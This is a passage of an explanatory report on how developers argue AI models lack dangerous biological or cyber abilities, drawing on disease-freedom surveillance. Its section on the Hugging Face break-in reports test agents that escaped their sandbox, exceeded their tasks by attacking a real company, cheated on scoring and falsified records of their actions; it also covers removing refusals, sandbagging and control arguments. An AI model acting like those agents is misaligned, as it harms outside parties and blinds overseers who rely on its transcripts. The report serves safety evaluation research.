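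Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. For the Llama models, they did this by fine-tuning on just 51 examples. The gap between the versions with and without refusals grew with model size, presumably because larger models had more knowledge that refusals could withhold. Developers of open-weight models usually tested only the versions with refusals intact. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested theirs without them.

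### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a skilled adversary could make the model, and whether the result would go beyond what other models already offered. They studied biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the company's threshold for it.

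The researchers first trained away the model's refusals, with little effect on its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

One biology test shows why both kinds of training were necessary. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%, and the retrained model scored higher.

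Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. Their argument relied mainly on the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, the level beneath Critical in its risk framework. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss was still no more capable than o3 after this training, it should be below High too.

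On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three. On four further tests, run with SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but often by a small margin. This comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the other open-weight models, because the researchers had not retrained those.

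The extra training hardly helped with hacking. The model still performed worse than o3, and neither could complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but the defenders of a live system would probably notice them.

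The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help available from open-weight models. Even the retrained version performed below o3 on average, so they inferred that it was also below High. OpenAI considered these findings when deciding to publish the model.

### The outside review and the missing threshold

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted nine of them, including more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance,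 so it corrected the test and retested all the models.

METR also asked which results would put a model at High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders could see that the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 or lower, but they had to take OpenAI's word that o3 was below High. The margin may have been small. In July 2025, weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had started treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

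### The adversary's skill and budget

Wallace and colleagues use "worst case" to mean the worst that one kind of adversary could do. This adversary has expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers also used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few outsiders could match. The results therefore probably overestimate what a small criminal group could do.

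These estimates may be too low for a government or a large company, and METR notes that nobody asked it to consider actors with more resources. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could start from those weights without paying for any of that training.

Even the imagined adversary might have done better than the researchers, who used fairly small training sets and gave the model only basic tools. They also didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

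That filtering seems to have been too light to make much difference. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut.

### Filtering hazardous text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training text much more heavily. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models had the same design but different training text, so the researchers could see what the filtering had changed.

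The researchers started with a list of terms associated with biological threats. The stricter of their two filters discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from the final stage. The gentler filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

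To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, the team tested the models on harmless questions about related biology. A model could beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing any biology, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which a model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

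The filtered models did about as well as chance on this second version. They did somewhat better on multiple choice, though still worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The team then retrained the filtered models on hazard-related biology papers, for 10,000 updates to the weights and 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models learned some of the missing material but stayed well behind the unfiltered model. By contrast, safeguards that suppress knowledge a model already has usually fail within a few hundred updates.

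Filtering did not help when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, and it made the passages harder for the models to use. But no combination of safeguards withstood retraining when the models were also given a passage containing the answer.

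### The history of a model as evidence

WOAH recognized countries as rinderpest-free on historical grounds, and the case that a model trained on filtered data lacks a dangerous capability also rests partly on history. The record of the model's training data gives evaluators reason to expect that it lacks the dangerous knowledge, and they use tests to check.

In the formula for a clean result, filtering lowers p, the probability before testing that the model has the ability, while retraining before the test raises S. If S is 0.8 and filtering lowers p from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability that the ability is absent after a clean result rises from 0.83 to 0.98. Nobody has measured how much filtering lowers p, and the halved biology data in gpt-oss suggests that a light filter may barely change it.

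A good filter also reduces the worry about sandbagging, because a model can't hide knowledge it never acquired. Password-locked models often recovered a hidden skill after training on a single example, so a model that still lags after 305 million tokens of further training is probably learning the material for the first time. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such resistance to further training could also support an argument that a closed model lacks a capability.

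The difference between uncovering an ability and teaching it matters less for an open-weight model, because the attacker ends up with a model that has the ability either way. A developer cannot control what people teach a published model the way a country free of rinderpest could control which cattle crossed its border.

### Reasoning and looking things up

Rinderpest virus could come only from other rinderpest virus, so a country with no infected animals and no imports would stay free of the disease. Knowledge is different because people, and perhaps models, can work out one fact from others. In a discussion with O'Brien (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a model that knew nothing about bombs could still use general chemistry and physics to work out how to make one. Preventing this would mean removing the knowledge or the reasoning ability that makes the model useful.

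*Deep Ignorance* can't settle the matter because it tested small models, mainly on factual questions, which don't require a long chain of reasoning.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models that learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins, which biologists use for tasks such as predicting the effect of a mutation, and removed viral proteins from the training data. When they removed only some families of virus, the models did worse mainly on those families, so training on related viruses had not made up for the missing data.

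But further training on permitted data brought some of the ability back. The researchers fine-tuned their largest filtered model on mutation experiments that involved no viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of viral mutations and 33% on a second set. These models don't reason in words, so the result is weak evidence about whether a language model could deduce a hazardous procedure. It does show that a filter can let through data that helps with the forbidden subject.

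Filtering may be less effective for hacking than for biology, since hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model still did better than its predecessor.

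The timing may have limited the effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which may already have learned much of what the company later tried to keep out.

A model can also look up what its training left out. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues thought this would give attackers little extra help, because attackers could run the same searches themselves. O'Brien no longer finds that reassuring, because by autumn 2026 AI agents could find the information and also do much of the work. Despite already knowing how to code, O'Brien reports "tremendous uplift" from agents that automate experiments. O'Brien now thinks filtering training data is not enough on its own for open-weight models, and worries that the original paper was too optimistic.

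### What a retraining budget covers

These studies support a claim of absence only up to a stated amount of retraining, with particular data and methods. The amounts differ enormously.

| Model | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | By a simulated adversary with a computing budget of at least $1 million | Below o3 on average |
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens, at about $50 per run | Still behind the unfiltered model |
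| Filtered protein model, 3 billion parameters | Up to about $79 of computing | Caught up with the unfiltered model |

The $50 figure is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the *Deep Ignorance* retraining cost about $200. Either sum is too small to support a strong claim. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. *Deep Ignorance* is more cautious, acknowledging that 300 million tokens is not very much and that anyone able to run the first 100 updates could probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

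Attackers need training data as well as computing power, and the data can be expensive. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining and its accompanying test cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly hazardous training data would probably be harder to assemble. The difficulty varies by field. For example, most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. Models can also produce some of the training data. OpenAI made part of the data it used to retrain gpt-oss by having o3 insert errors into published laboratory procedures.

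Larger models cost more to retrain. For the protein models, matching the unfiltered version cost about $1 in computing at 150 million parameters, about $15 at 650 million, and between $47 and $79 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but they have not tested any.

Developers may also be able to raise the cost of an attack by changing how they train the original model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also suppressed medical knowledge during the original training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining text as a model protected by filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, a $50 attack would cost $1,000, which might discourage a curious teenager but not an organised group.

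Comparing a model with existing ones, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, has a different weakness. Each new open-weight model can bring the field closer to a dangerous level even if it is only slightly more capable than the last. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well. Open models also follow the best closed models closely. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that puts the gap at four to seven months.

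Any claim that depends on a budget weakens over time, because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. The developer of a closed model can test it again when the old claim expires, and add safeguards or withdraw the model if it fails. Published weights stay in circulation after the claim expires, so the developer of an open-weight model has to allow for future attackers before release. If the cost of a given result halves every year, a result that costs $1.6 million today will cost $100,000 in four years. A developer who wants the claim to hold for four years against an attacker with $100,000 therefore has to test with $1.6 million.

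## Combining evidence that a model cannot mount serious cyberattacks

A developer judging whether a model could mount a serious cyberattack can usually draw on more than one test. These may include capture-the-flag challenges, trials in which people attack a practice system with the model's help, and attempts by security experts to misuse the model. Each can miss a real ability, so the developer has to judge how much the results establish together.

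*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how such evidence could support an argument that a model cannot mount serious cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote it while working at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The template shows where the evidence would go but contains no results from a real model.

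### From a broad claim to test results

The template's top-level claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test this directly, so Goemans and colleagues divided it into narrower claims until each was specific enough to support with evidence.

They first separated familiar kinds of attack from new ones that AI might make possible. Testers can't write tests for an attack nobody has thought of, so for new kinds of attack, a developer would monitor how people used the model after release, revise the safety case if something unexpected appeared, and keep a procedure for taking the model offline quickly.

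For familiar attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically skilled person with no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues thought developers could concentrate on the risk models with the easiest attacks, because an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks probably cannot help with difficult ones.

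The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the real attack. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To set a threshold, researchers would ideally have apprentices and non-experts attempt the same challenges with only internet search. Such a study is expensive, and its volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

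Testers can have a person work through these tasks in conversation with the model, or have the model work as an agent, either alone or with occasional hints. A developer may need to test more than one of these settings, because someone with technical skills could build an agent that hacks better than a person who asks the model for advice. The final evidence might be that the model scored no higher than an apprentice in each setting. The developer also has to show that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the gains become small and none of the remaining failures has a trivial cause.

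The template also records defeaters, or reasons a claim might be wrong despite the evidence for it. For example, commercial pressure might lead testers to pick tasks that the model does badly on, or a government might use a secret collection of software flaws to train the model better than the testers could. Writing these down lets a critic challenge a particular step instead of the whole conclusion. But some important steps in the template are assumptions without evidence, including the claim that testers have thought of every way they might underestimate the model.

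### When a model gets close to the threshold

AISI did not expect this kind of argument to work indefinitely. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains why confidence should fall as test scores approach a danger threshold. A small error in the test matters little if the model is far below the threshold, but it could change the conclusion if the model is just below. The threshold could also be too high, and a more capable model is more likely to be sandbagging.

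*Safety Cases* also rates inability arguments as potentially strong evidence, but says they will not extend to very capable systems. An AI system that could do half the economy's cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. As models improve, developers would therefore have to move to control arguments, which hold that safeguards prevent a capable model from causing harm. Later they might have to argue that the model would behave well even without those safeguards, and eventually rely on the judgement of other AI systems.

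Control arguments still contain claims of absence. A developer that relies on a filter has to show that users cannot get around it, and one that relies on an isolated test environment has to show that the model cannot escape.

### No way to add up the evidence

Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that their template treats each claim as either true or false, even though a developer would be more confident in some claims than others. They suggested giving each claim a probability and using these to work out a probability for the argument's overall conclusion, but left this to future research.

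This could change the conclusion a great deal. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and each has a probability of 0.95. If they are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. A reader who checked the claims one at a time might find each convincing and still have a 40% chance of accepting a faulty argument. (The model might be safe anyway, since a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.)

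The template also has no rule for combining several imperfect tests of the same ability. If a model fails the capture-the-flag challenges and volunteers also get no benefit from using it, the two results together should be stronger evidence than either alone. Goemans and colleagues asked how evidence that is inadequate piece by piece might be adequate when combined. Veterinary epidemiologists had already worked on this problem.

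### Scenario trees and the Swiss cattle surveys

Before 2007, a country that wanted to show it was free of an animal disease could calculate the strength of the evidence from a properly designed survey. It usually had other evidence, such as farmers' reports and slaughterhouse inspections, but experts could only weigh this by judgement. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a way to assign each source a sensitivity and combine these sensitivities into one figure.

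Their method uses a scenario tree, a branching diagram of what would happen if the disease were present. As the veterinary survey *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* explains, some branches divide the population into groups with different risks. Later branches show whether a farm or an animal is infected and whether surveillance detects it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence of events. Adding the results for all paths that end in detection gives the chance that surveillance will detect the disease at one randomly chosen farm.

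*Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* (Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues, 2011) used the method to design surveys for two viral diseases of cattle, infectious bovine rhinotracheitis (IBR) and enzootic bovine leucosis (EBL). Switzerland had been free of both since 1994 but still tested cattle every year to support its claim. Each survey had to have a 99% chance of detecting the disease if 0.2% of herds were infected (the design prevalence), or about 104 of the country's 52,176 cattle farms.

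The researchers identified five risk factors for IBR and asked 15 experts how much each one increased a farm's risk. The experts then saw the median answers and could revise their own.

| Risk factor for IBR | Share of farms | Most likely increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle go to summer pastures or shows | 40.1% | 4 times |
| Farm brings in more cattle than usual for its size | 28.6% | 4 times |
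| Farm is near the border and a larger road | 10.0% | 4 times |
| More than 21 other cattle farms within 1 km | 12.3% | 2 times |
| Farm has imported cattle | 0.2% | 4 times |

If being near the border were the only risk factor, the calculation used for rinderpest in border districts would give a farm near the border a 0.62% chance of infection and any other farm 0.15%. The full tree for IBR repeats this for all five factors, which gives 32 combinations. With the experts' most likely values, a farm that has every factor except imported cattle has about a 4.3% chance of infection, 128 times that of a farm with none of the five.

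The blood test had a sensitivity of 99.3%. At the design prevalence, testing one of these high-risk farms therefore had about a 4.2% chance of detecting IBR, compared with 0.2% for a farm picked at random.

Blickenstorfer and colleagues planned a random sample of farms and a targeted sample of those that experts considered high-risk, each with a sensitivity of 90%. They included the random sample in case the experts were wrong. If the two samples are independent, both miss the disease with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the combined sensitivity is 99%.

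| | IBR | EBL |
|---|---|---|
| Farms in the random sample | 1,158 | 1,150 |
| Farms in the targeted sample | 83 | 600 |
| Total | 1,241 | 1,750 |
| Farms needed with random sampling alone | 2,259 | 2,243 |
| Reduction in the cost of the survey | 40% | 8% |

The saving was much smaller for EBL because the researchers had found only three risk factors for it, and the experts thought these raised the risk less.

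The experts' estimates were hard to check in a country without the disease. In 2009, an IBR outbreak affected three Swiss farms, all of which had at least one of the risk factors. This is weak support for the estimates, because about 60% of all Swiss cattle farms had at least one, so three farms picked at random would all have one about 22% of the time. One of the three farms had four risk factors, which is stronger support because few farms had so many. Even if the estimates were completely wrong, the random sample would still provide 90% sensitivity.

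The researchers also acknowledged that they had not considered dependence between risk factors. Some factors do seem to occur together, since 125 farms had every factor except imported cattle, compared with about 73 expected if the factors were unrelated. Two factors that often occur together may partly reflect the same route of infection, and multiplying their effects would then count that route twice.

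### A scenario tree for hacking ability

A scenario tree for an AI model could start with the attacker, the tools and the target. Testers would then assume that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks at some minimum success rate, and estimate how likely each source of evidence is to reveal that ability.

Take the capture-the-flag challenges. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that they require the dangerous ability, a 0.8 chance that the testers' prompts and tools bring it out, and a 0.95 chance that the scoring recognises a success. Multiplying these gives a sensitivity of about 0.6. Let the trial with volunteers have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the experts' attempts at misuse 0.4. All these figures are illustrative. If the three sources are independent, the chance that at least one reveals the ability is

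$$S = 1-(1-0.6)(1-0.5)(1-0.4)=0.88$$

Each of the three sources is weak evidence alone, but together they would miss an ability to mount serious cyberattacks only 12% of the time. If the probability that the model lacks this ability started at 0.5, clean results from all three would raise it to 0.89.

A developer would have much less data than the Swiss researchers, who could use a national register of every cattle farm to count how many had each risk factor. There is no register of attackers and the tools they might use, and the developer would have to get the sensitivities from reference models or expert opinion. Drawing the tree would still let a critic see which estimate the conclusion depends on most.

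### When every source has the same weakness

The figure of 0.88 depends on the three sources failing for unrelated reasons. All three might use the same poor software for running agents, or the model might recognise each test and underperform. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that such a shared cause blinds every source, and that the sensitivities above apply only when it does not. The total is then

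$$S = (1-0.3)\times 0.88 = 0.62$$

Three clean results would now raise the probability of absence from 0.5 to only 0.72. More tests with the same weakness would not help much, because the total sensitivity could not exceed 0.7 even if they were perfect in every other way. The closed villages in Borno limited polio surveillance in the same way.

A source of evidence that doesn't share the existing tests' weakness can therefore add more than a more sensitive test that has it. Adding a fourth test with a sensitivity of 0.9 but the same weakness would raise the total sensitivity from 0.62 to 0.69. A source without that weakness would raise it to 0.77, even with a sensitivity of only 0.4. For example, testers who build their own agent software might find an ability that doesn't appear with the developer's standard software.

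Martin, Cameron and Greiner included ways to allow for dependence between sources of evidence. For more complicated systems, epidemiologists can use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that show how each event affects the probability of others. These can include a shared cause explicitly, but few epidemiologists have used them for this purpose, partly because the software is difficult to use.

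The calculation still needs an estimate of how likely the shared cause is. Clean results cannot provide one, because the ability may be absent or all the tests may have failed together. Developers could learn more by applying every method to the same set of reference models. In the example, all the methods would miss the hidden ability in 12% of the models if they were independent, but in 38% if they shared the weakness. This comparison would detect only weaknesses that the reference models reproduce.

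### How confidence falls after the test

Even a good combined result applies only to the period when the testers collected the evidence. Just as cattle can bring a disease back into a country, people can give a released model new abilities by connecting it to better tools, prompting it more effectively or training it further. Google's Naptime project gave GPT-4 Turbo new abilities through better tools and instructions.

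Ausvet's calculation for repeated periods can show the effect. If the probability of absence is P today and the chance that someone introduces the ability is i each month, the probability after t months without new tests is

$$P_t=P(1-i)^t$$

With P = 0.95 and i = 0.05, the probability falls to 0.81 after three months, 0.70 after six and about 0.51 after a year. If a regulator required a probability of at least 0.9, the claim would expire after one month.

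If i is 1% a month, the probability after a year would be 0.84, but if i is 10%, it would be 0.27. The same veterinary review warns that the chance of introduction is almost impossible to estimate from data, because introductions are rare and happen in different circumstances. Better tools for AI models appear often, but developers would need to know how often one makes a harmless model dangerous.

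New tests can restore confidence. If a developer ran independent tests with a total sensitivity of 0.62 every month and never found the capability, its confidence would settle at about 0.97 after each round. But a weakness in this month's tests will probably still be there next month, which would make repeating them much less informative than this calculation suggests.

Changes between tests also matter. *A stochastic simulation model to determine the sample size*, an earlier Swiss study of the IBR virus, describes an older method that allowed for new infections between surveys but not for their spread to other herds. The method therefore suited only diseases that spread slowly. Improvements to AI tools can spread very fast, because once someone publishes a better agent program, anyone can try it with many models.

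Goemans and colleagues advised developers to follow public rankings of AI agents for signs of such improvements. Because some people would keep their best methods secret, they also advised developers to set cautious thresholds. The developer of a closed model can still withdraw it if the argument fails, but would lose money. Goemans and colleagues listed this incentive to keep the model available as another defeater.

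### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (OpenAI, 2026). It had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers it uses in its products.

The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages, and used it to get online. They then combined other flaws with stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's working systems. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack, and OpenAI's team also noticed the unusual activity.

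Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

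Together, the agents achieved some things that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. A test of one isolated agent would have had little chance of revealing what such a group could do, and neither repeating it nor adding two more tests of isolated agents would have fixed this weakness.

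The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. If automatic scoring, a monitor and a human reviewer all depend on the same transcript, a false record can mislead all three.

The incident is stronger evidence about AI systems in general than about any one model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to the unreleased model, which the company calls a research prototype. The incident does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol could have broken in alone, or that a customer could have broken in using the public version with its safeguards on. But the target was a real company whose staff were defending it, and OpenAI concluded that the abilities its models had shown in simulated attacks also work in the real world.

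The 2024 template mostly covered how a model might help a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues described attacks by AI systems acting on their own as speculative, and suggested that later research might cover them. The Hugging Face attack came 20 months after they published the template.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run without human help. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results measured the models' ability, not what the public versions would do. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre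 called the recent advance a "major step change" in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

A general claim that frontier models cannot mount serious cyberattacks is therefore false. Clean results from other tests cannot make it true, just as finding a thousand healthy herds would not show that a country with a confirmed case of rinderpest was free of the disease.

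### Narrower claims that remain

Developers can still make claims about a particular model and target. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the Zero Energy simulation in any attempt. Yet agents running the same model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, alongside the more capable prototype. The failed attempts are evidence of how the model performs in that simulation with the institute's tools, but not that it cannot contribute to a serious attack.

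Evaluators can also compare a model with others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on a test of turning a known flaw into a working attack. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed leading American models by a wide margin. Such a comparison needs no danger threshold, and a test that is too easy or too hard affects every model. But the comparison can mislead if the testers bring out one model's abilities better than another's.

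Showing that a model is less capable than the leading models is also weak evidence that it is safe when the leading models are themselves dangerous. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model is 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. AISI estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months, based on two other recent models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap is still about six months in December 2026, the best open-weight models will match the leading closed models of around June 2026, by which time Mythos Preview had already completed The Last Ones.

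Inability arguments are still reasonable for models far weaker than these, if the margin allows for better tools and for groups of agents working together. Their developers could also word the claim more cautiously. The European Union did this for classical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats that is hard to rule out because it has a long incubation period and no test for live animals. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that since 2013 the EU has recognised countries as having a "negligible risk" of the disease rather than as free of it.

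For the strongest models, developers can claim that safeguards stop users from getting help with serious attacks. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers for the test, so the incident does not refute this claim. But the isolated test environment was also a safeguard, and the agents escaped it through a flaw OpenAI did not know about.

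## Claude Opus 4 and decisions made when absence cannot be shown

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had put on any earlier model. The company had designed these safeguards for models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied them to Opus 4 although its tests had not established whether the model could do this.

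Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy at the time applied stricter rules, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to any model that reached the threshold and to any model that the company had not yet determined to be far enough below it. The company had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary, partly to practice running them. The decision to protect Opus 4 therefore did not depend only on how the model performed.

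### What the tests found

In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test has a fairly low bar, and if a model fails it, the testers conclude that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test has a higher bar, because passing it should show that the model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests typically involve a human uplift trial, in which researchers compare people working with the model to people working without it.

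Anthropic ran an uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much as the internet group. All participants still made critical errors.

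In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 times the internet group's score and judged that a model reaching five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out danger. That was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the internet group's true average had been 22% instead of 25%, the same score with Opus 4 would have been 2.86 times as high, which is above the limit.

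The upper limit, a ratio of five, is harder to defend. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI point out that five times 25% is 125%. If no plan could score more than 100%, the highest possible ratio was four, and no result could have reached the limit. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

The table compares the trial with three of Anthropic's other tests. In the two virology tasks, the model had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols without human help.

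| Test | Limits | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the internet group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is dangerous | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules the ability out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Concern begins at about 27 of 33 answers as good as an expert's | 17 | 17 |

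These results conflict. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology task, but on the weapons questions it did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out mark on both virology tasks, but Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold and released it with ordinary safeguards. Deloitte's experts had found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The marks alone did not settle the decision for either model, so both decisions depended on how Anthropic weighed the evidence.

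Some tests had also become too easy to support a claim of absence. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22.1%, and even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of real laboratory work. A developer whose model passes such a test therefore loses its evidence of absence but gains little evidence that the danger is real. Early in 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris had predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that inability arguments would fail over the next year.

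### Three verdicts on a capability

A developer can claim that a capability is "shown absent" if a search did not find it and probably would have if the model had it. Veterinary services made this claim about rinderpest, and Anthropic made roughly the same claim about Sonnet 4.

"Not shown present" is much weaker, because it means only that nobody has demonstrated the capability. It applies both to a model that has failed every test in a thorough search and to one that nobody has tested.

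"Cannot be ruled out" means that the evidence leaves too high a probability that the model has the capability. Opus 4 had not been shown to have the capability, but the capability could not be ruled out either. Two companies could therefore agree about every test result and still act differently, if one requires proof of danger before adding safeguards and the other requires proof of absence before leaving them off. WHO's smallpox commissions required proof of absence, since they could only accept a country's claim to be free of smallpox or say what more it had to do.

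The better rule depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is K times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the probability p that the model is dangerous satisfies

$$p>\frac{1}{K+1}$$

If K is 100, safeguards are justified at any probability above about 1%. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller or the safeguards more burdensome might set K at 2 and apply them only if the probability exceeds one in three. Much of the disagreement about precaution is about K, which no test of the model can measure.

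### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

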